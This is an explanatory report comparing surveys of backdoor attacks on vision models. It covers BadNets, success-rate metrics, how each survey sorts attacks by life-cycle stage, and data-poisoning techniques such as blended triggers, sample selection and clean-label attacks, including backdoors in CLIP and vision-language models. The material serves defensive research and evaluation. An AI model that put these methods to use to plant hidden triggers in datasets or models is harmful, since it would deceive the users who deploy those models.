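# Backdoor attacks on vision models: what the surveys say about each life-cycle stage, large models and the physical world

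## What a backdoor is and how its success is measured

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger is a pattern, object or change to the input that an attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. In a vision model (one that takes in or produces images), the trigger might be a small yellow square on a photograph of a stop sign, and the model might respond to it by answering "speed limit". Some researchers call a backdoor a "trojan".

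Attackers can plant backdoors because the people who use a vision model have rarely made all of it themselves. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), an early survey of the field, describes three common ways to save effort by leaving part of the work to strangers: downloading a dataset that someone else collected, paying an outside platform to do the training, or using a model that someone else has already trained.

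### The BadNets attack

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). A user wants an image classifier but lacks the computing power to train one, so she sends the network's design and her training images to an outside trainer, who is the attacker. The trainer returns the trained parameters, the numbers that determine what the network computes. The user tests the network on images she has held back and accepts it if it classifies enough of them correctly.

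Their first trial used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training pictures and brightened one pixel, or a small pattern of pixels, in the bottom right corner of each copy, where ordinary MNIST pictures are always dark. They changed the labels of the copies to a digit of their choice, added the copies to the original training pictures and trained the network on the combined set.

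Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) explain in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that the network learns the backdoor because of what the altered pictures have in common. Suppose a handwritten 7 with the bright pixel added is labelled 4. The strokes don't help predict that label, but the pixel does, and it is very easy to learn. So the network comes to rely on the pixel when it is present and still relies on the strokes when it isn't. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their digit networks that responded specifically to the trigger.

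They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. On ordinary pictures, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network. On pictures with the trigger, the network gave the attacker's digit at least 99.91% of the time. The user's acceptance test would miss the backdoor because none of the pictures she held back has the bright pixel.

A second trial used photographs of American road signs, onto which Gu and colleagues digitally pasted a sticker of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note. Depending on the sticker, the network classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. But with the bomb sticker as the trigger, accuracy on unmarked speed-limit signs fell from 88.3%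 to 76.3%, which a user who checked each class separately might well have noticed. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This test used only one photograph of one sign, and triggers that work on edited image files often fail in front of a camera.

BadNets is now mostly a baseline for other work. Goldblum and colleagues note that other researchers got the same effect in 2017 with far fewer altered examples and no control over training. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 attacks against 16 defences and found that most of the defences easily remove the basic BadNets attack. But nearly all later attacks that work through training data build on the BadNets idea, and researchers still judge them by roughly the same measures.

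### Poisoning rate, clean accuracy and attack success rate

The *target label* is the output the attacker wants when the trigger is present. Usually all inputs share one target label, but Gu and colleagues also built a network that classified each digit carrying the trigger as the digit one higher.

The *poisoning rate* is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered:

$$\text{poisoning rate} = \frac{\text{altered training examples}}{\text{all training examples}}$$

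*Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs, not already of the target class, that receive the target label. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its true label, $T(x)$ for the same image with the trigger added, and $t$ for the target label. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y]$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t]$$

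In an invented example, an attacker alters 500 of the 50,000 images in a training set, a poisoning rate of 1%. (If the attacker instead adds 500 marked copies, as in BadNets, the set grows to 50,500 and the rate is 0.99%.) The test set has 10,000 images in ten equal classes. A model trained on the unaltered set gets 94.0% of them right and the backdoored model 93.8%. The backdoored model therefore gets 20 fewer images right, a difference nobody is likely to notice.

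Now the tester adds the trigger to the test images. One thousand of them already belong to the target class, so the tester counts only the other 9,000. The model gives the target label to 8,820 of those, or 98%.

The tester leaves out the other 1,000 images because counting them would inflate the attack success rate. A model with no backdoor that is unaffected by the trigger will still give nearly all of them the target label, because that is their correct label. If the tester counts them, this model gets an attack success rate of about 10%. With two equal classes the rate would be about 50%, and with a hundred about 1%.

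For a strong attack, the mistake makes little difference, since counting all 10,000 images would give at most 98.2% instead of 98%. It matters much more when testing a defence, because the attack would still appear to succeed 10% of the time on a perfectly repaired model.

Papers differ on whether the success rate excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define the rate over the whole test set. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) excludes these inputs in its formula. An early paper, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), leaves them out when it tests a wrong trigger but does not mention leaving them out of the main success rate. Comparing low success rates from two papers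 therefore requires checking their formulas first.

Even with the exclusion, a clean model may score above zero, because some of its ordinary mistakes land on the target label and the trigger may cover part of the object. In the road-sign trial, yellow squares cut the clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. The same squares cut the accuracy of a backdoored network, which Gu and colleagues had trained to give random wrong answers, to 1.3%. About eight points of the drop therefore came from the squares alone, so a fair test also runs the marked images through a clean model. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) deals with part of the problem by counting only inputs that the backdoored model classified correctly before the trigger was added.

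*Robust accuracy* is useful for assessing a model that a defender has tried to repair. Wu and colleagues define it in their benchmark as the share of triggered inputs that get their correct label. For inputs outside the target class, the correct label and the target label are different, so robust accuracy and attack success rate add up to at most 100%. In the invented example, only 180 images don't get the target label, so robust accuracy is at most 2%. After a defence, the sum may fall well short of 100% because many triggered images get neither the target label nor the correct one. A car with a repaired model could then still mistake a stop sign for a warning sign. Wu and colleagues found this kind of shortfall often on datasets with 100 or 200 classes, and much less on datasets with 10 or 43.

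### How backdoors differ from poisoning and adversarial examples

Ordinary data poisoning and adversarial examples are easy to confuse with backdoors. Ordinary data poisoning corrupts the training data but needs no trigger later. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to see, so that a model whose training was not tampered with gets it wrong. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the three attacks by when the attacker acts, as does *Trustworthy Large Models in Vision* (Guo, Xu and Liu, 2023).

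| Attack | Does the attacker touch training? | Does the attacker touch the test input? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data poisoning | Yes | No | The model does worse in general, or fails on particular unaltered inputs |
| Backdoor | Yes | Yes | The model works normally until the trigger appears |
| Adversarial example | No | Yes | An honest model fails on the altered input |

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared a backdoor with label flipping, a poisoning attack that changes labels but not images, on MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures. The backdoor's attack success rate was at least 96.7% in every condition, while the largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.3 percentage points, with a fifth of the training data poisoned. The classifiers included a random forest and a linear support vector machine, which are much simpler than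 the networks in BadNets, so backdoors are not limited to deep learning.

A narrower kind of data poisoning is harder to tell apart from a backdoor. Li and colleagues describe attacks that preserve general accuracy but make the model fail on a few test images the attacker chose beforehand. An ordinary accuracy test would miss these attacks, as it would a backdoor. But their damage is limited to those images, whereas a backdoor attacker can add the trigger to new images for as long as the model is in use.

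Backdoors differ from adversarial examples in where the weakness comes from. An attacker using adversarial examples finds a flaw left by normal training, which Li and colleagues note usually takes many queries to the model. A backdoor attacker created the flaw and already knows the trigger that exploits it. The distinction is not always clear, since some adversarial patterns work on many images and look just like triggers. However, retraining the same network from scratch on clean data removes the backdoor, but probably leaves the network vulnerable to adversarial examples.

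The table's two questions are a good first way to sort attacks, but some backdoors fit them only loosely. Li and colleagues describe backdoors whose trigger is a natural feature of the scene, such as a green car, so the attacker can wait for one to drive past instead of editing the input. An attacker can also install hidden behaviour without touching the training data, with a weight attack, which directly changes the stored parameters of a trained model.

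### Three conditions in symbols

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning*, put all these attacks into a single framework, organised around the stages of a model's life. (Baoyuan Wu is the first author of both this survey and the benchmark.) They set three conditions:

- *Stealthiness*, $S$: the change to the input, or to the model's parameters, should be hard to notice.
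- *Benign consistency*, $C$: on ordinary inputs the model should agree with a human.
- *Adversarial inconsistency*, $I$: on the attacker's inputs the model should disagree with a human.

In their notation a subscript 0 marks something benign and a subscript $\varepsilon$ something the attacker has altered. So $x_0$ is an ordinary image with correct label $y_0$, $x_\varepsilon$ is the image with the trigger, $y_\varepsilon$ is the target label, and $w_0$ and $w_\varepsilon$ are the parameters of an honest and a corrupted model. The attacker looks for the $x_\varepsilon$ and $w_\varepsilon$ that make the sum $S + C + I$ as small as possible. For a backdoor the three terms, slightly simplified, are

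$$S = D(x_0, x_\varepsilon), \quad C = L(f_{w_\varepsilon}(x_0), y_0), \quad I = L(f_{w_\varepsilon}(x_\varepsilon), y_\varepsilon)$$

Here $D$ measures how different two images are, and $L$ is a loss, a penalty that shrinks as the model's output gets closer to the given label. The second term is small when the corrupted model labels ordinary images correctly, and the third is small when it gives triggered images the target label. To describe an adversarial example, Wu and colleagues replace $w_\varepsilon$ with $w_0$ in the last two terms. The attacker then has to use the uncorrupted model and can change only the image.

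Clean accuracy tests the second condition and attack success rate tests the third. Stealthiness has no single agreed measure. A visible trigger can still qualify as stealthy, because a person who sees a yellow square on a stop sign still sees a stop sign. Li and colleagues have a similar formula with an adjustable weight on the risk that someone detects the altered images. Setting that weight to zero gives BadNets.

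### Life-cycle stages and large vision models

An attacker's options depend on which stage of the model's life cycle they can reach. During *data collection*, people gather and label images, and an attacker may be able to add some without ever seeing the model. During *training*, a computer sets the model's parameters using those images. The dishonest trainer in BadNets attacked at this stage. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset for a particular task, and that model may already contain a backdoor from whoever made it. At *deployment*, the finished model runs on a server or device, where an attacker might tamper with its stored parameters or present the trigger. Surveys divide the life cycle differently, and Wu and colleagues count five stages.

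The stages matter more as models grow, because fewer users can afford to train their own. The survey by Guo and colleagues covers several kinds of large vision models, which are broadly pre-trained models that take in or produce images. Image-text encoders such as CLIP turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers, called feature vectors, which are close together when a caption fits a picture. CLIP can then sort pictures into classes it wasn't specifically trained on by comparing each picture with the class names. Other developers use such a network as a pre-trained encoder, a ready-made first part for their own models. Image generators such as DALL·E and Stable Diffusion make pictures from written descriptions, so the trigger can be in the text. In one attack that Guo and colleagues describe, a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one makes the generator follow the attacker's description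 instead. Vision-language models such as LLaVA and GPT-4V take images and text and answer in text.

It is less obvious what counts as a success for vision-language models, object detectors and image generators than for classifiers. *CBV* (2026) reports a backdoor that makes Qwen-2.5-VL, a vision-language model, describe people as dogs, so a group of skiers resting in the snow becomes a group of dogs. Success rates across four vision-language models ran from about 82% to 88%. The paper also reports scores for caption quality, since there is no single correct caption to check against. For object detectors, which draw a box around each thing they find, *AnywhereDoor* (2025) divides the number of boxes the attack changed by the number it aimed at, so a crowded street scene counts for more than an empty one. For one attack on Stable Diffusion, Guo and colleagues list no success rate, only a score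 for how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones. A 90% success rate on a detector therefore measures something different from 90% on a classifier, and neither can be compared with the Stable Diffusion score.

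## How the surveys divide the life cycle

The surveys put the same attack under different headings because they sort attacks by different properties. Suppose a company downloads a trained image encoder that its publisher has backdoored, then fine-tunes it on its own photographs. One survey lists this attack under "pretrained" models, another under "training" and a third under "model parameter modification". A reader who looks under the wrong heading could easily conclude that a survey omits the threat.

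### What each survey covers and sorts by

Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, sort attacks by what the attacker can reach and which part of the pipeline this affects. They posted the survey in July 2020 and covered text, audio and other data as well as images, along with defences. They list six "attack surfaces":

- *Code poisoning*: the attacker tampers with software that other people use for training.
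- *Outsourcing*: the user hires a dishonest trainer, as in BadNets.
- *Pretrained*: the user builds on a model that the attacker has published.
- *Data collection*: the attacker gets altered examples into the training set.
- *Collaborative learning*: the attacker is one of many participants training a shared model.
- *Post-deployment*: the attacker tampers with a model that is already in use.

This list suits a reader who wants to know which supplier or colleague could have planted a backdoor. Gao and colleagues also roughly rate the success of attacks on each surface: very high for outsourcing, high for collaborative learning, and medium for pretrained models, data collection and post-deployment. Code poisoning requires the least access, since the attacker sees neither the training data nor the model, and Gao and colleagues think it could reach the most victims. These are qualitative judgements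 from 2020, so they shouldn't replace measured success rates for a particular system.

Li and colleagues first posted their survey in the same month and revised it later. They wanted something more detailed than a list of attacker capabilities, so they mainly divide attacks into those that poison training data and those that don't. They then sort the poisoning attacks by properties such as whether a person can see the trigger, whether the labels look correct and whether every image carries the same trigger. Most of the attacks they describe target image classifiers.

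They also compare the three scenarios, in which a user relies on an outside dataset, training platform or finished model. A dataset supplier controls only the data, a platform also controls how training runs, and a model supplier controls everything except what the user does with the model afterwards. An attack that needs only the dataset therefore works in all three scenarios. Conversely, a defence designed for a user who received only a finished model also works for a user who trained the model herself. The three scenarios leave out Gao and colleagues' code poisoning. A user could collect her own data, train on her own computer and still be using a library that someone had tampered with.

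In December 2020, Goldblum and colleagues posted a broader survey of dataset security, which covers spam filters and recommendation systems as well as vision models. Their main distinction is between backdoor attacks, which require access to inputs after training, and training-only attacks, which don't. Among backdoors, they separate triggers that work on any model trained on the poisoned data from attacks tailored to one particular model. Their survey is the natural choice for someone assembling a dataset, who has to worry about training-only attacks too.

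Wu and colleagues sort attacks mainly by when they happen, using five stages: pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference (the use of the model on new inputs). Their survey covers only attacks, mostly on image classifiers. The project website, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), also lists a companion survey of defences that uses the same five stages. Wu and colleagues first posted the attack survey in February 2023. The University at Buffalo's record dates the version in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* to May 2026, while the project website dates it to 2025.

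Abbasi and colleagues posted the most recent of the five surveys in September 2025. It is the only one limited to computer vision, and it covers object detection, segmentation (labelling every pixel) and video as well as classification. They sort attacks by several criteria, including the type of trigger, how the attacker labels the altered images and what task the model performs. The stage of the attack is only one of these criteria, with three values: dataset poisoning, model parameter modification and inference-time injection. They say that one attack may belong under several headings.

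For a particular vision system, Abbasi and colleagues' survey is a sensible starting point for finding recent attacks on the same task. Gao and colleagues' attack surfaces can then help identify who could carry them out. Wu and colleagues' survey is the most useful for working out exactly what an attacker must control. The 2020 surveys still cover older attacks well, but an attack can't be ruled out because they don't list it. For example, they predate BadEncoder (2022), the standard attack on pre-trained image encoders.

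### The categories side by side

The table matches each survey's attack categories to the four life-cycle stages used in this report. The match is approximate because some categories cover more than one stage.

| Survey | Data collection | Training | Fine-tuning | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Data collection | Outsourcing; collaborative learning; code poisoning | Pretrained | Post-deployment |
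| Li and colleagues | Third-party datasets | Third-party platforms | Third-party models | Some direct changes to weights or structure |
| Goldblum and colleagues | Basic and clean-label backdoors | Backdoors in federated learning | Transfer learning; backdoors added to pre-trained models | No separate category |
| Wu and colleagues | Pre-training | Training | Training, under "partial control" | Post-training; deployment; inference |
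| Abbasi and colleagues | Dataset poisoning | Dataset poisoning; model parameter modification for federated learning | Model parameter modification | Model parameter modification; inference-time injection |

Wu and colleagues treat training a large model and then fine-tuning it as a single stage shared between different trainers. They call this "partial control of training process" because the attacker controls the initial training and the user controls the fine-tuning. The attacker's main difficulty is making the backdoor survive whatever fine-tuning the user does. Wu and colleagues' examples come mainly from language models. Abbasi and colleagues say more about image encoders, under model parameter modification.

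Most people now use "pre-training" for the first, broad round of training that produces a model such as CLIP. Wu and colleagues use it for everything before training starts, mainly collecting and preparing the data. Their survey therefore classifies poisoning a dataset as a pre-training attack and poisoning a pre-trained encoder as a training attack.

"Post-training" has a similar problem, since developers of large models often use it to mean fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues use it for the stage after a clean model has been trained, when an attacker can edit its parameters directly. The table lists this attack under deployment, but it belongs under fine-tuning if the user later fine-tunes the edited model.

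The surveys also disagree about what "deployment" means. Wu and colleagues use the word only for attacks that flip bits, the ones and zeros that encode the parameters, in the memory of the phone, camera or server running the model. They place showing the model a triggered image in a separate inference stage. Gao and colleagues say that post-deployment attacks happen "particularly during the inference phase", and they include changes to stored model files as well as to memory. Li and colleagues list deployment as a step of training, because they mainly distinguish inference from everything before it.

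Abbasi and colleagues describe bit flips as deployment-level attacks but put them under model parameter modification, which they label "post-training". Their inference category covers attacks in which the attacker creates the trigger, or makes some other necessary change to the input, when the model is already in use. So of two defenses described as working "at deployment", one might check the model's memory for changes while the other screens incoming images, and neither could replace the other.

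### Attacks that appear under different headings

Most of the remaining disagreements arise because a survey can classify an attack by when the attacker acts, what the attacker alters, or when the effect appears.

Two surveys place backdoor attacks on federated learning at different stages. In federated learning, many devices train copies of a shared model on their own data and send their changes to a central server, which combines them. An attacker who controls one device can send a change that carries a backdoor. Wu and colleagues put this under training because the attacker acts during training, and they note that the attacker has access to only part of the training data. Abbasi and colleagues put it under model parameter modification because the attacker sends altered parameters. They label that category "post-training", which is misleading here because the shared model is still in training.

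Gao and colleagues treat collaborative learning as a separate attack surface, partly because the server isn't allowed to see the participants' data and so can't inspect it for triggers. Goldblum and colleagues discuss federated learning twice, once for attacks without a trigger and once for backdoors. Li and colleagues cover it in their chapter on data poisoning, along with other unusual forms of training. That placement is a little imprecise, because a participant can alter the model update directly without changing any data.

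Input-aware dynamic triggers are more confusing because Abbasi and colleagues discuss them under both dataset poisoning and inference-time injection. In this attack, which Nguyen and Tran published in 2020, a second network produces a different trigger for each image. The attacker makes the trigger for a new image at inference, but the attack works only because the model learned to respond to such triggers earlier, so inference doesn't give the attacker a new way into the system.

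Listing the attack under the dataset heading could lead a defender to check the wrong thing. Li and colleagues classify it by its trigger, as "sample-specific", but they note that the attacker has to control the training loss, not just supply altered images. Wu and colleagues put it under training for the same reason, listing it once for training the model and the trigger generator together and once for its special training procedure. A user who sends a clean dataset to a dishonest trainer could still get back a model with this backdoor, so inspecting the dataset beforehand would not protect them.

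The surveys' labels vary most for the Trojaning attack, which Liu and colleagues published in 2017. The attacker takes a published model, designs a trigger that strongly activates certain neurons, uses the model to generate substitute training images, and retrains part of the model on them. Gao and colleagues list this under pretrained models, but add that it partly belongs with outsourcing because the attacker expects the victim to use the model as it is. They say that if the victim fine-tunes it for a new task instead, the trigger may cause mistakes but can't make the new model predict a class the attacker chose.

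Li and colleagues mention the same attack under both optimised triggers and attacks that don't need the original training data. Goldblum and colleagues classify it as an attack on a specific model. Abbasi and colleagues put it under both dataset poisoning and the direct manipulation of neurons and parameters. Each category describes part of what the attacker does.

Wu and colleagues put the Trojaning attack in their deployment chapter, among attacks that flip bits in memory. That placement is hard to justify, since the attacker retrains the model in the ordinary way and then passes it on. Their own description of the post-training stage fits it better. They seem to have grouped it with the bit-flip attacks because several of those follow a similar sequence of choosing neurons, designing a trigger and then changing the model.

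Wu and colleagues' survey lists subnet replacement under both post-training and deployment. The attacker trains a small network that reacts only to the trigger, then replaces a narrow slice of the victim's network with it. The survey describes this under post-training as an attack that doesn't require knowing the parameter values, and under deployment as a weight attack with a trigger. It cites a different paper for each stage, but the method is essentially the same. The difference is whether the attacker changes the model in a file before installation or on the device that runs it.

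Li and colleagues classify subnet replacement as a change to the model's structure, because the attacker disconnects the new subnet from the rest of the network, while Wu and colleagues classify it as a change to the weights. Both classifications are reasonable, since an attacker can cut a connection by setting its weight to zero, without changing the model's specified architecture.

The surveys differ on attacks that add a whole new module to the network. Li and colleagues treat this as another structural backdoor, while Goldblum and colleagues say it falls outside the standard threat model (the usual assumptions about what an attacker can do). Gao and colleagues include it under pretrained models but note that a user could detect it by checking the architecture against its specification. That check might well miss subnet replacement.

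### Does a direct weight change count as a backdoor?

Wu and colleagues separate weight attacks from backdoor attacks, even when a weight attack uses a trigger. They say that a backdoor attacker trains the corrupted model from scratch, while a weight attacker slightly changes the parameters of a clean model. They therefore reclassify the attack its inventors named the "handcrafted backdoor" as a weight attack.

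The distinction also appears in their formulas. For a weight attack, the stealthiness term $S$ and the consistency term $C$ each have one more part than they do for a backdoor (again slightly simplified):

$$S = D(x_0, x_\varepsilon) + D(w_0, w_\varepsilon)$$

$$C = L(f_{w_0}(x_0), y_0) + L(f_{w_\varepsilon}(x_0), y_0)$$

The new part of $S$ is small when the corrupted parameters $w_\varepsilon$ are close to the honest ones, $w_0$. The new part of $C$ requires the honest model to have worked properly. The third term, $I$, stays the same.

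There are two good reasons to keep weight attacks separate. First, some of them don't use a trigger. The attacker flips bits so that the model gets one chosen, unaltered image wrong, which isn't a backdoor on the definition used here. Second, a clean version of the model existed before the attack, so the owner has something to compare the altered model against. A user whose trainer was dishonest may never have had a clean copy. The project website for *Adversarial Machine Learning* lists "fingerprint verification", a check on the model's integrity, among the defences at deployment.

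Gao and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Abbasi and colleagues all count direct changes to a model's weights as backdoors when a trigger activates them. Goldblum and colleagues appear to agree, since they suggest that backdoor research explore embedding triggers directly in the weights.

Wu and colleagues also apply their dividing line inconsistently in their own survey. They list layer-wise weight poisoning as a training-stage backdoor, although its attacker retrains a clean pre-trained model on poisoned data. The Trojaning attacker also retrains a clean model, yet they call that a weight attack. If a training-stage attack has to train the model "from scratch", both should be weight attacks.

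It is simpler to use "backdoor" for what the model does and "weight attack" for one way of making it do that. A weight attack installs a backdoor only if it makes the model respond to a trigger, so changing the answer for a single unaltered photograph doesn't count. This usage also matches what a tester can observe, because a model that labels every stop sign bearing a yellow square as a speed-limit sign will have the same attack success rate whether someone trained it to do so or edited its parameters afterwards.

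The surveys disagree about how to classify feature-collision attacks. In such an attack, the attacker subtly alters some training pictures of fish so that the model later mistakes one particular photograph of a dog for a fish. Gao and colleagues include this among data-collection backdoors, while noting that it uses no trigger. Goldblum and colleagues classify it as a training-only attack. By the definition above, it is ordinary data poisoning because it has no trigger, even though the altered pictures keep labels that look correct.

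### Placing a new attack

A reader who comes across a new attack can place it without choosing one survey's scheme, by recording four things from the paper:

1. **Who acts.** This might be someone who contributes images, a hired trainer, the author of a software library, the publisher of a model, or another customer on the same server. If the attack needs two people, or one person in two roles, record both.
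2. **What they can change.** "Access to training" is too vague. Altering images, changing labels, rewriting the loss and editing finished parameters are different powers. It also helps to record what the attacker must know, such as the network's design or the user's eventual task.
3. **At which hand-over the change enters.** A hand-over is a point where one party passes data, code or a model to another. The stage of the attack is the stage at which the harmful change enters the system, even if nothing goes wrong until much later. For a change to a running machine, with no hand-over, record what the machine was doing at the time.
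4. **When the trigger is applied.** This is usually when the model is in use, so it says little about how the backdoor got in. But if there is no trigger, the attack isn't a backdoor. If something else has to happen before the trigger works, record that too.

Wu and colleagues describe an attack that shows why the third and fourth answers need to be separate. The attacker trains a large model that behaves normally even when the trigger is present. When the user compresses the model to fit a smaller device, the compressed version has a backdoor. The trainer carries out the attack, and the harmful change enters when the trainer delivers the model, so this is a training attack. But the trigger works only after the user compresses the model. A test of the delivered model would not find the backdoor, so the user has to test the compressed one.

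Other attacks span two stages of the life cycle. Abbasi and colleagues describe work by Dong and colleagues (2023), in which an attacker prepares a model during training so that it appears harmless until a single bit in memory flips at deployment. The backdoor needs both changes, so protecting the device's memory could stop it even if the user has already accepted the model.

Abbasi and colleagues also describe an attack by Cai and colleagues (2024) that uses Rowhammer, a way of flipping bits by repeatedly accessing nearby parts of memory. The flips happen while the user is fine-tuning the model, so by the third question it is a fine-tuning attack. It could succeed even if the downloaded model and the user's own images were both clean. Abbasi and colleagues discuss it alongside other deployment and hardware attacks, and bit flips usually suggest deployment.

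Papers sometimes use "backdoor" for an attack that is closer to an adversarial example. AnyDoor (2024) uses one pattern that works across many images to control a model that takes both images and text. Abbasi and colleagues list it under inference-time injection and say that attacks of this kind may need no earlier access to the model's training. If the attacker has changed only the input, nothing was planted in the model, and checking the model's supplier would not prevent the attack.

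## Threats at data collection

At data collection, the attacker can alter some of the training examples but has no control over the training itself. She might sell a dataset to a company, or own a website whose pictures are collected for a dataset. Wu and colleagues note that users of very large datasets can't check every image and have trouble telling malicious errors from random ones. A network may therefore contain a backdoor even if the user trained it on their own computers with code that no one had tampered with.

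### The parts of a poisoned example

A poisoned example is a training example that the attacker has altered. Wu and colleagues describe how she makes one with a four-part formula:

$$x_\varepsilon = g_3(g_1(\varepsilon),\, g_2(D_0)), \qquad y_\varepsilon = g_4(y_0)$$

Here $D_0$ is the original dataset and $y_0$ is an image's correct label. The function $g_1$ makes the trigger, $g_2$ chooses the images, $g_3$ combines the two and $g_4$ assigns the label. In the first BadNets trial, $g_1$ produced a bright pixel, $g_2$ chose training pictures at random, $g_3$ put the pixel in the bottom right corner and $g_4$ replaced the true digit with the attacker's. (In places the survey also uses $g_2$ for the combining step, which seems to be a slip.)

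The four choices aren't independent. For example, an attacker who wants to leave the labels correct can only choose images that already belong to the target class.

### Making the trigger

A visible trigger, such as a sticker, is easy to make. But someone who looks through the dataset may become suspicious on finding the same sticker on many images with the same label. Wu and colleagues list four ways to hide the trigger. The attacker can blend a second image into the picture, store the trigger in the least significant bits of the pixel values, add an adversarial pattern too slight to see, or distort the picture slightly. Blending is a weighted average of the original image $x_0$ and a trigger image $r$:

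$$x_\varepsilon = \alpha x_0 + (1-\alpha)\, r$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, the trigger image contributes only a tenth of each pixel's value.

Subtler triggers usually require more poisoned examples. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, trained CLIP models on data poisoned with several kinds of trigger. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, a visible patch on 0.01% of the training images gave an attack success rate of 100%. A blended cartoon, a colour filter and a slight warp gave 75.9%, 78.7% and 83.8% respectively, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Huang and colleagues searched only coarsely for the lowest rate that worked, so the tenfold difference is approximate.

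The results changed a lot with a different image encoder, the transformer ViT-B-16. At the same 0.1% poisoning rate, the blended cartoon's success rate rose to 95.8%, while the filter's fell to 41.4% and the warp's to 12.2%. An attacker who doesn't know which network the user will train therefore can't count on a subtle trigger working.

The attacker also has to choose between designing the trigger by hand and optimising it by computer. A hand-made trigger requires no knowledge of the dataset or the model, but Wu and colleagues point out that it is not guaranteed to work or stay unnoticed. Optimising a trigger usually requires sample images and a pre-trained model to test it on.

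A third option is to use something already in the scene as the trigger, such as racing stripes on a car. The attacker then changes the labels but not the images. However, an inspector could notice the wrong labels, and any car with racing stripes may activate the backdoor when the attacker doesn't want it to.

### Choosing the images

Most attackers in the literature choose the images they poison at random. This is easy, but some poisoned examples implant the backdoor more effectively than others, so a careful choice can reduce the number needed. Wu and colleagues describe a method that trains a trial model, keeps the poisoned examples that the model repeatedly learns and then forgets, replaces the others, and repeats the process. Another method needs no trial model and uses a ready-made feature extractor to find a varied set of images whose features change little when the trigger is added.

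Selection mainly helps an attacker who has plenty of images to choose from, such as a dataset supplier. An attacker who controls a few websites has to use whatever images those sites host.

*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) shows how much careful caption selection can help a backdoor triggered by a phrase in the text. The attacker wants the poisoned CLIP model to return pictures of boats when a search query contains the phrase. The first picture returned was a boat 98.7% of the time with carefully selected captions, and 78.9% of the time with randomly chosen captions and the rest of the method unchanged.

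But selection can't always make up for a low poisoning rate. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, attacks with selected examples almost always succeeded on film reviews at a poisoning rate of 1% or 2%. On a hate-speech dataset, they failed completely at a rate of 0.5% and succeeded only about 60% of the time at 10%.

### Combining the trigger with the images

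The simplest way to combine a trigger with the chosen images is to add the same trigger to each one, in the same place. The network learns this repeated pattern easily, but Wu and colleagues note that the repetition also helps defenders identify the poisoned images.

The attacker can instead vary the trigger's position or pattern at random, or compute a different trigger from each image. One attack computes the trigger with a neural network that hides a message in the picture, so the altered pixels depend on what the picture shows. Unlike the input-aware attack, it doesn't require control of the training loss. However, the attacker has to run the same network on every new image she wants the model to misclassify, so she must be able to edit the image before the model receives it.

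### Why correct labels can still teach a backdoor

Finally, the attacker chooses the label, and can use several triggers with different targets instead of a single target label. Huang and colleagues attacked CLIP with three triggers and several targets, and succeeded 74.7% of the time on the ResNet-50 and 36.2% on the transformer.

Changing labels is a simple way to teach a model the backdoor, but anyone who sees a picture of a cat labelled "dog" can tell that something is wrong. In a clean-label attack, the altered images keep labels that look correct to a person.

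Suppose a training set of 50,000 images contains 5,000 images of dogs, and an attacker adds a small grey square to 500 of those. Every label is still correct, so checking the labels one at a time won't reveal the attack. But every image with the square shows a dog. If the network learns to associate the square with the label "dog", it may also classify a cat with the square as a dog.

This simple version often works poorly because the network can recognise the dogs by their appearance without learning the square. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) addressed this by using adversarial perturbations and generative models to make the poisoned images harder for the network to classify while keeping them plausible to a person. The network then relies on the trigger because it is easier to learn. It still learns what dogs look like from the unaltered pictures,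 so it can continue to classify ordinary pictures correctly.

Wu and colleagues also describe the hidden trigger attack. The attacker takes a normal picture of a dog and a picture of a cat with the trigger, then changes the dog picture slightly so that a pre-trained model gives it nearly the same features as the marked cat. A person still sees a dog, with no obvious trigger. But a network trained on enough of these pictures learns to associate the features of a marked cat with the label "dog", and will probably misclassify new pictures of cats with the trigger. The attack targets one source class, here cats, and relies on the pre-trained model representing images in much the same way as the user's network.

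Clean-label attacks often have to alter a large share of the target class. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) altered 10% of the target class and got success rates of only 48.2% and 1.8% for two well-known clean-label attacks, so it raised the share to 50% for its main tests. *HaS-Nets* (2020) altered 25% and reached success rates of 61% on pictures of clothing and 93% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

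These percentages are shares of one class, not of the whole dataset. In a dataset with ten equal classes, half of one class is 5% of all the images. With 1,000 equal classes, altering every image in the target class would give a poisoning rate of only 0.1%. An attacker can also photograph real objects to use as clean-label triggers, but these triggers then have to work when captured by a camera.

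### Poisoning the data used to train CLIP

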